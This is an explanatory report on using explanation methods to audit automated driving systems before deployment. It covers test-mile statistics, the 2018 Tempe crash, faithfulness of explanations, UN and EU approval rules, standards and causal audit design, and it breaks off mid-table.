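# Using explainable AI to audit automated driving systems before deployment

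## Automated driving systems, audits before deployment and explanation methods

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active, without a human supervising. Robotaxis are the best-known use. The American company Waymo reports more than 200 million miles driven this way in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). SAE International, an engineering body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the full scale. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves but only inside a bounded area. Every ADS is designed for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which together are called its operational design domain (ODD).

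Much of the software in an ADS consists of neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data and contain no rules that a person could read. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable. Its tools, called explanation methods, produce human-readable accounts of why a model gave a certain output. Before deployment, an auditor can use them to look for faults that test drives have not revealed.

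### How an ADS works, and what an outsider can inspect

The traditional design is a chain of separate modules that starts with sensors. The cars Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 each had one roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance by the time light takes to return), eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Perception software combines the sensor signals into a list of objects, each with a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", a position, a heading and a speed. Localisation works out the car's own position, which Uber's system did mainly by matching lidar data to a detailed map. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those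 predicted positions, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An outsider can log what passes from one module to the next. If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, the log shows whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction got her path wrong or planning failed to act on a correct forecast. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes two weaknesses of this modular design. Hand-made interfaces and rules cope badly with rare situations, and a small error in perception can grow as it passes through the later modules.

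An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to controls. Its output may be only a list of waypoints, pairs of coordinates that give the car's intended position at successive moments. The network computes these waypoints from pixels through millions of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end model. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company had earlier kept to modules "because it was so much easier to debug" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). He added that Tesla had found it very hard to write human values as code.

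A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces both a driving plan and language. Hu and colleagues write its general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, lidar points, the car's speed and perhaps an instruction, such as to turn left at the next junction. F is a large vision-language model that turns the input into an internal representation, and H converts that representation into an action a. Depending on the design, the language model produces the action directly or passes guidance to a separate planner, which can enforce physical limits. Some recent models also produce a reasoning trace, a written set of reasons that accompanies the plan. *ExploreVLA* (2026) gives the example of Alpamayo-R1, whose developers tied a written "Chain-of-Causation" to the predicted trajectory.

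Researchers often say the added language makes these models more transparent. Hu and colleagues call them more interpretable than their predecessors, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes models without language for offering no principled way to inspect their reasoning. The gain is less certain for an auditor, because the language is another output of the same opaque network, and someone still has to establish that it describes what produced the plan.

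Waymo describes its mixed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The components of its model exchange embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers with no individual meaning, but the model also produces explicit objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout that other software can check. The later stages receive both the embeddings and the objects, so a correct list of objects does not prove that the plan was based on it. A separate onboard layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo has a commercial interest in comparing this design with single end-to-end systems. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai was talking about competitors when he warned of the risks of such systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

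### Audits before deployment and investigations after a crash

In an ex-ante audit, someone other than the developers examines a driving system before it is approved or deployed. The auditor usually works from a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). *2.8 Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance for the automotive industry, defines the system auditor as someone who inspects design processes and operations for compliance with regulations and guidelines. It distinguishes the auditor from the regulator, who sets the rules, and the accident investigator, who looks for the cause of a crash.

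A well-known argument for explanations in driving is that investigators need them after a crash. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) retells the "Molly problem" of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone. There are no witnesses, so the investigators depend on an account of what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. They are asking about a single past event with a known outcome.

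An auditor has to assess a class of future situations, with no particular event to start from. For example, the auditor may ask whether a system will yield to children crossing alone at any hour and anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD), including on streets where nobody has tested it. A correct explanation of one output may give an investigator most of the answer, but for an auditor it is one sample, useful only to the extent that the same reason applies across the class.

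Several bodies can carry out such an audit. An approval authority is the government body that grants or refuses permission to put a type of vehicle on the road. It often relies on a technical service, an organisation it designates to run tests and examine documents. An independent assessor is an expert or firm outside the development team that a manufacturer or an authority hires to judge the safety case. Their powers and access to the software vary by country.

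### What test miles can show

Driving the car and counting its failures seems the natural way to judge it, and for rare failures the method breaks down. Suppose that a system has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving n miles without such a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of F that would have made so clean a record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

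(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0.

For small F, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F, so F ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures in n independent trials is therefore about 3/n. For example, a car that passes 3,000 independent trials without a fault may still fail about once in 1,000 trials.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans suffered 32,719 of them in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS does no worse, its developers would need

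n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. That is the best case. If deaths do occur and the developers want to know the rate to within 20%, they need to observe about 96 of them, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. Less severe outcomes are easier to bound because they are more common. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives roughly 4 million miles.

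Fleets have grown since 2016, but the difficulty remains. Even if a fleet had driven 200 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. Fleets also accumulate that many miles only after deployment. The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change, but developers keep retraining their software.

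In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the problem objected to Kalra and Paddock's framing. They treat the car as if only its mileage were known, but in practice every company takes precautions that justify some confidence before the car is driven. The researcher would instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove even then, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The objection therefore strengthens the case for an audit, because someone has to check the basis for the earlier confidence.

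Simulation can supply many more miles. Waymo distinguishes replay of recorded traffic, in which other cars do not react to the ADS, from closed-loop simulation, in which they do. Closed-loop simulation is closer to real traffic, but it can only produce situations and reactions that the simulator's builders, or the models they trained, can generate, so it will not reveal faults that appear only outside that range.

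### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's cars had already travelled that test route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the whole loop, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles there, or about 0.2% of the 275 million miles.

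The sensors detected the woman in good time. From the car's own data, the NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the neighbouring lane |
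| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Most of the table follows from the software discarding an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. That history, a record of earlier positions, would have shown something moving steadily across the road. Without it, the software by default treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

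Another rule delayed braking for most of the time that was left. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. If the collision could no longer be avoided after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

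The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and step in, as her job required, because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake without the one-second delay. When the company simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and the newer software differed from the old in many ways. Because the newer software classified her correctly, the test provides little evidence about the effect of the change to the tracking rule. To isolate that effect, an auditor would need a controlled change, an experiment that alters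 one factor, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect on behaviour.

An auditor working before deployment hopes to find faults like this one, where a design choice is harmless on thousands of drives but dangerous in a foreseeable situation. Finding this fault would not have required an explanation method, because the rule was part of the design and a reviewer who read the tracking logic could have asked what happens to an object whose class keeps changing. This judgement relies on hindsight, and the NTSB did not make it. But an end-to-end network could learn the same behaviour from its training data, and a reviewer would then have no explicit rule to inspect.

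### The families of explanation method

This section uses a hypothetical example to introduce the methods. An ADS slows down in the rain as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting beside a parked van.

An attribution is a set of scores for input features, or a map over image regions, that shows how much each feature or region contributed to an output. In the scene, it might be a heatmap over the camera image, brightest where the pedestrian stands. Many attribution methods work backward through the network to compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each pixel.

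A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the system's output. One example is that the car would have kept its speed if the pedestrian had stood one metre further from the kerb. An auditor can check such a claim on a test track or in a simulator.

A structural causal model is a directed graph of variables, with equations relating them, that an analyst can use to compute the effects of interventions. The variables might include rain, camera image quality, pedestrian detection and the car's speed, and the analyst could compute how heavier rain would affect the speed. Someone has to draw the graph first, and a missing arrow can make the results wrong.

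A reasoning trace for the same moment might be "slowing because the pedestrian may step out". Reasoning traces are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but only models that generate language can produce them.

An inspectable intermediate output is a result that the system computes while producing its plan, such as the list of detected objects or their predicted paths. Such outputs would show whether the software had classified the figure by the van as a pedestrian and expected her to cross. Modular systems routinely produce them, but an end-to-end model does so only if its developers built them in.

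### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

A model may stop at a red light behind another braking car and produce a reasoning trace that gives the red light as the reason. If a car ahead was also braking at the red light in most of the training recordings, the model may have learned to respond to brake lights alone. That would be a shortcut, a cue that a model relies on because it coincided with the right answer in training, though it is not the proper reason for that answer. The explanation would then be plausible to a driver but unfaithful, and the car would run a red light when no car was braking ahead. An auditor can test for this by removing the leading car from the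 scene, leaving the light red, and checking whether the model still stops.

According to Omeiza and Kunze, researchers usually test faithfulness quantitatively, for instance by altering the input and observing the behaviour, and assess plausibility with user studies. User studies have been more common in work on autonomous driving. Much of the published evidence that explanations of driving "work" therefore concerns people's trust and understanding, and an auditor cannot take it as evidence of faithfulness. A more direct check is to build a known fault, called a planted defect, into a test model and see whether the explanation method reveals it and the person reading the explanation notices it.

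An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the model in the example relies on brake lights, an accurate heatmap will be bright over the back of the car ahead and dark over the traffic signal. A reader who expects the heatmap to highlight the signal may conclude that the heatmap is wrong, when it has correctly revealed a fault in the model.

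## What approval rules and safety standards require, and whether they require explanations

The law where a vehicle will run and the standards its manufacturer has chosen to follow determine whether an auditor can demand to know why its driving system behaves as it does. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in which governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles, approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

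### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26

The two texts share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties, as the law blog Inside Global Tech (2026) explains. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and those countries accept one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. A GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each government decides whether to write it into national law.

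According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The requirements for driving behaviour are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the GTR, under which "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance limits and prescribed no technology, so a manufacturer could submit a chain of modules or a single end-to-end network.

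Because there is no numerical target to meet, the manufacturer has to persuade an assessor through its safety case. It must also run a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and independent external auditors examine that system periodically. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

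A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described this balance to WP.29 in March. He explained that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts WP.29.)

Assessors can still run their own tests, called confirmatory tests. In the European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. SAE's *ADS: Confirmatory testing* (2026) limits the purpose of these tests to verifying that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate, but also lets the assessor request evidence on further scenarios. Under another proposal, UNECE's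 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer repeats the test after an apparent failure. If the result is the same, the manufacturer develops a remedy and gives the assessor evidence of it. If the results differ, the manufacturer and assessor discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

For a learned system, this procedure can leave the cause of the failure unknown. Suppose a car fails to yield to a pedestrian under an umbrella, and the manufacturer retrains the network on more scenes with umbrellas until the car passes the test. The assessor still would not know whether the network now recognises people whose heads are hidden or only people under umbrellas. To find out, the assessor would need to test other scenarios, such as a pedestrian carrying a large box at head height.

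### Legal status and guidance

Regulation No. 185 is legally still a draft. The UN Secretary-General notified the parties to the 1958 treaty on vehicle regulations on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by about 30 January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It would enter into force on the day of adoption, except for parties that had objected or had declared that they would not yet apply it. This timetable rules out the earlier date forecast in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which was about a month after the June vote.

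GTR 26 is already established. According to UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026), twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom, voted for it by consensus, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It puts no duty on any manufacturer until a country adopts it. Under the procedure in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each party is expected to begin a national process for incorporating some or all of the text, and a party that concludes it cannot do so gives WP.29 the reason in writing.

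A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both texts. GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, sent it to WP.29 for consideration at the November 2026 session, with possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Its topics include how manufacturers should structure a safety case and what evidence they should supply. The May draft, UNECE's *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), offers explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations". Such guidance could recommend an explanation method as useful evidence but could not require one.

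### Artificial intelligence in the UN rules

None of the summaries of the UN rules by Sidley, Inside Global Tech, Gardner and UN News lists a duty to explain a learned model's decisions. The drafters discussed artificial intelligence, however. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and vehicle manufacturers, submitted *ADS: Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence* (2025) in connection with the draft GTR.

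The requirement closest to an explanation concerns recorded data. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data on the performance of its ADS, and Sidley reports that the January draft requires the manufacturer to supply information that helps others interpret the data. The data can show what the system detected and when it braked. With an end-to-end network, the data may show only the sensor input and the resulting path, and a guide to the data format would not explain why the network produced that path.

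Assessors can ask for reasons less directly through the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car yields to pedestrians throughout its operational design domain (ODD), an assessor can ask what supports that claim for places where nobody has tested the car. The manufacturer may answer with more tests, an analysis of what the network responds to, or both.

The assessor's position has some weaknesses. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes and summarizes vehicle regulation documents, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The British government and its vehicle approval agency have also considered whether a supplier could have an ADS approved separately from the vehicle that carries it, and listed the possible withholding of information among the difficulties.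 A vehicle manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier may be unable to answer an auditor's questions about how the network was trained.

Japan directly raised the problem of opaque models in an October 2026 paper. It said end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on costly high-definition maps. It also raised three concerns: outsiders can see little of how these systems reach decisions, their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that regulators first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

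The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both texts in its second phase, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The European Union

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets its own binding rules for type approval, the procedure in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This benchmark seems easier to meet than the UN's competent and careful driver, because it includes careless drivers.

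The regulation comes closest to requiring reasons in the information document that a manufacturer files with its application. That document must outline the software architecture, for example in a block diagram, and give the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". It must also explain in general terms the design provisions that keep the vehicle safe during faults and disturbances and when conditions exceed the ODD.

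A manufacturer can describe the logic of hand-written software by pointing to specifications and design reviews. For a neural network, it can describe the training data, the training objective and how engineers selected the final version, but this does not explain which cues the network uses. A high-level description can also leave out faults in hand-written software. A block diagram of Uber's system would have shown a tracking module, but probably not the rule that discarded an object's history.

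From 2022, an EU small-series scheme let manufacturers register up to 1,500 automated vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this cap, at first only for automated valet parking. It limits these vehicles to 30 km/h while they park themselves and adds a list of test scenarios.

Those scenarios test the car's behaviour. In one of them, testers place the "smallest relevant object" on the car's intended path in up to eight positions, for instance behind a curve or near the top of a downward ramp, and check that the car stops. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking feature can detect and react to. The difficulty of the test therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer declares, although the approval authority sets the pass criteria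 and can add scenarios. A pass shows that the car stops for this object in these places, but not which features of the object made it stop or whether it would also stop for a child crouching in poor light.

Most of the duties that the EU's 2024 AI Act sets for high-risk systems do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new implementing rules on AI safety components under the vehicle safety law. Regulation 2022/1426 is one of the implementing rules under that law. The recitals, which give the reasons for the March 2026 amendment, do not mention the AI Act.

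Under these requirements, a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Even if the Commission carried them over in full, they would not require an explanation of each driving decision. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but that right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

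### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the United Kingdom its own system for authorising self-driving vehicles, alongside type approval. The Act requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft in June 2026. Gardner expects British approvals to follow the UN rules closely, but in July the government still had to develop secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and the monitoring of vehicles in use.

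The United States has no federal rule on the safety of ADS. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not adopt the UN text as regulation. The requirement that standards be objective would also make it hard to mandate explanations, because NHTSA would need an objective measure of whether a manufacturer had explained its system adequately.

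American policy is moving towards lighter rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 that remove obsolete text from the federal standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over ADS and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. Meanwhile, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance and has invited comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists 15 possible chapters for the guidance, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems and testing methods. None is specifically named as covering explainability or artificial intelligence.

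In January, China's representative told GRVA that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. After the June vote, China said it was willing to implement the GTR.

### Auditing the company that trains the model

WP.29 also has a separate working group on artificial intelligence, whose work extends beyond ADS and whose first product is a draft reference document. The May version, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence: Initial consolidated draft reference document* (2026), covers perception, planning and end-to-end driving systems, as well as software that monitors drivers and passengers. The June version, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies risks at each stage of a model's life cycle, from specification and data management to monitoring in use. It lists insufficient documentation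 and traceability among the risks that affect the whole life cycle. The practices it presents for managing these risks are illustrative, so an auditor can draw questions from the document but cannot use it to require answers.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to this group that regulators audit an AI management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the audit would cover how a company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors its products. The system would complement the management systems that manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would also remove the need for AI test procedures for individual products and for repeat approval of model updates.

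The proposal has practical advantages, since manufacturers retrain their networks often and an authority that repeated its whole assessment after every update might never finish. A test written for one kind of network may also be useless for the next. But a company can follow a sound process and still produce a model that relies on a shortcut. For example, a car may learn to stop for brake lights instead of red signals. The company's records may still show careful data handling, and the model may still score well in validation because brake lights and red signals also appear together in the validation data.

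The proposal also departs from GRVA's 2022 position. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GRVA held that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needed approval, and OICA's expert agreed. If authorities no longer assess each update, they will depend more on the manufacturer to notice when a retrained model has a new fault.

### Voluntary standards

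Technical standards are more detailed than the laws, but a manufacturer must follow them only if a law or contract requires it. They still influence approval, because manufacturers use them to structure their safety cases and assessors use them to judge whether the work is complete.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers who follow it search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off such behaviour, and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios they do not yet know about. An explanation method could help in that search, but the standard does not require one. The EU regulation, which is binding, similarly defines operational safety to include freedom from unreasonable risk due to missed or false detections and to disturbances such as fog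 and shadows.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who use it derive safety requirements for the AI component and argue, with supporting evidence, that the component meets them. The specification treats explainability as one of several properties, such as robustness, that may matter to safety. A developer can therefore argue that a particular component needs little explainability if other evidence is strong enough.

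UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. Developers work through long lists of hazards and topics, including machine learning, and an independent assessor checks whether the safety case addresses them adequately. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. Manufacturers may use evidence about why a model produces its outputs, but they do not have to.

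IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, is the only one of these four standards devoted to transparency. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users, certifiers and accident investigators, so that a customer or regulator can specify how much transparency a product must offer each group. At one level for users, a person can ask why the system just acted as it did. At a higher level, they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation, which resembles asking for a counterfactual explanation. The answers are not necessarily faithful, so an auditor would have to test their faithfulness separately.

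### The dispute over requiring explanations

Eriksson (2026) finds that EU approval tests the behaviour of the whole system and leaves its mechanisms opaque. The information document makes them only slightly less opaque, because it outlines the architecture but does not show which cues a network has learned. Sanchi (2026, *AI and Society*) regards explainability as a foundation of safety and accountability.

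Governments and industry have disagreed about this for years. In 2022 France's expert at GRVA called transparency the basis for trust in AI and said it was important to be able to check that such systems work properly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called in 2023 for transparency when authorities approve systems that contain AI. CLEPA and OICA replied for industry in their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that the existing regulations remained effective for AI "as currently used in vehicles". That qualification limits how far the reply applies to the end-to-end systems that Japan now wants regulators to examine. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems*, a paper published by SAE, argues that traditional approval is becoming inadequate for AI-driven systems, partly because they are opaque.

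People who favour judging outcomes argue that approval is meant to prevent harm, and that a car's ability to explain its decision doesn't protect the pedestrian it hits. Examiners also license human drivers on how they drive, without any theory of what happens in their brains. And regulators can measure behaviour without first agreeing on what counts as an explanation. For example, the European Commission presented the drafting group with a study of driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Indicators like this could warn an authority about a fleet before a serious crash. A duty to explain might reward manufacturers whose systems produce convincing explanations, whether or not they are true, or push manufacturers towards a model that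 is easier to interpret but drives worse.

An examiner who sees a learner driver yield to a pedestrian in a red coat can safely assume that the learner would yield to one in a green coat, because the examiner knows roughly how people see. Nobody has the same grounds for assuming this about a neural network, so the same test supports a narrower conclusion about an automated system than about a human driver. More testing reveals rare failures only slowly. Monitoring after deployment can catch failures that the tests missed, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

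The best argument for explanations is that an authority always approves a system for more situations than anyone has tested. If a car has stopped at red lights behind other cars, the authority can infer little about whether it would stop at an empty junction unless it knows that the car was responding to the signal and not to the brake lights ahead. Explanations also matter after a failed test, because a manufacturer that does not know why its car failed cannot show that its fix addresses the cause.

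As defenders of outcome-based approval can point out, the decisive check, removing the leading car, measures behaviour, so an authority could order it without asking for any explanation. But someone first has to think of that test among an enormous number of possible ones, and a faithful heatmap could suggest it.

Explanations deserve a place in approval if they help auditors find dangerous faults that the same time spent on scenario design and simulation would have missed. Neither the UN rules nor the EU regulation prevents a manufacturer from offering explanations as evidence. Auditors who want to produce their own need access to the model, or at least the ability to change its inputs and observe the results. A rule that guaranteed this access would probably do more for safety than a general duty to explain, which a manufacturer could satisfy with a plausible but untested account.

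## Choosing the audit question, the access and the explanation method

A typical claim in a safety case is that the system yields to pedestrians. Suppose an auditor uses an explanation method to find out why the car braked at a crossing in one recording. A heatmap highlighting the pedestrian will seem to confirm the claim, but so might one highlighting the kerb beside her, because nobody decided beforehand what would count against the claim.

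A useful audit question is whether braking depends on the pedestrian or on something that usually accompanies one. People mostly cross where there are painted markings, signs and cars that have already stopped, and the network could learn to brake for any of these instead. An explanation can get this wrong, but the auditor can check it by removing the pedestrian from the scene. If the heatmap attributes the braking to her but the car brakes just as hard without her, the heatmap was wrong.

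The auditor first chooses which output to explain, for example whether the car slows by at least 3 metres per second squared before a given point. The auditor then lists the cues the system might be relying on instead of the pedestrian, and finds places in the operational design domain (ODD) where people appear without those cues, such as a street where they cross between parked cars. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and an audit that used only recordings made at crosswalks would have missed this. Before running any test, the auditor also writes down which result would refute the claim.

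The figures in this log of 1,000 test passes are invented:

| Scene | Passes | Car braked |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a painted crossing | 450 | 441 (98%) |
| Pedestrian, no painted crossing | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Painted crossing, no pedestrian | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Neither | 450 | 9 (2%) |

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher level.

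Association describes which things tend to occur together. In the invented log, the car braked on 451 of the 500 passes with a pedestrian (90%) and on 57 of the 500 without one (11%). This gap of 79 percentage points looks like strong evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians.

Intervention concerns what would happen if someone put a pedestrian into the scene or took her out. Pearl writes this as P(brake | do(pedestrian)), where "do" marks a variable that the experimenter sets. The most direct way to find the answer is a controlled change. An auditor who has only the log can estimate it by assuming that painted crossings are the only thing that affects both where pedestrians appear and when the car brakes. Half of all the passes had a painted crossing, so

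P(brake | do(pedestrian)) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.59

P(brake | do(no pedestrian)) = 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.49.

The pedestrian herself therefore raises the probability of braking by only 10 percentage points. Without a painted crossing, the car fails to brake for four out of five pedestrians.

A counterfactual question concerns a single event that has already happened. For example, the car braked, and the auditor wants to know whether it would have braked if the pedestrian had not been there and everything else had been the same, including things nobody recorded. The auditor can approximate the answer by replaying the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian, but the comparison is only meaningful if the car behaves consistently when nothing changes. *Evidence to be provided on the development process*, a report by Marliere, Habib and colleagues from the French research project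 PRISSMA, describes tests of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot behaved slightly differently from run to run when the testers replayed the same simulated scenario ten times. Some of this variation may have come from the link between the simulator and the software. An auditor should therefore replay the unaltered scene several times and count a change as an effect only if it exceeds the variation between those replays.

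Tesla's campaign for European approval of FSD (Supervised) shows how easily an association can be mistaken for the effect of an intervention. FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system (ADS), because a human must supervise it. According to Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*, Tesla published a study comparing cars that used the system, with company engineers at the wheel, to all owner-driven Teslas in Europe. The cars using the system had not driven far enough to yield a crash rate, so Tesla compared substitutes such as horn use and hard braking. Any difference might be due to the engineers, or to where and when they drove. Tesla warned in small print that its comparisons were not causal estimates.

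### What access each method needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed inputs to a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developers built the model, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

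For an ADS, even black-box access takes some equipment, because the auditor needs a simulator, a test track or edited recordings to present a chosen scene. The main methods have these requirements:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled change | Outputs, and a way to alter the scene | Direct evidence of cause and effect; only patterns in logs remain |
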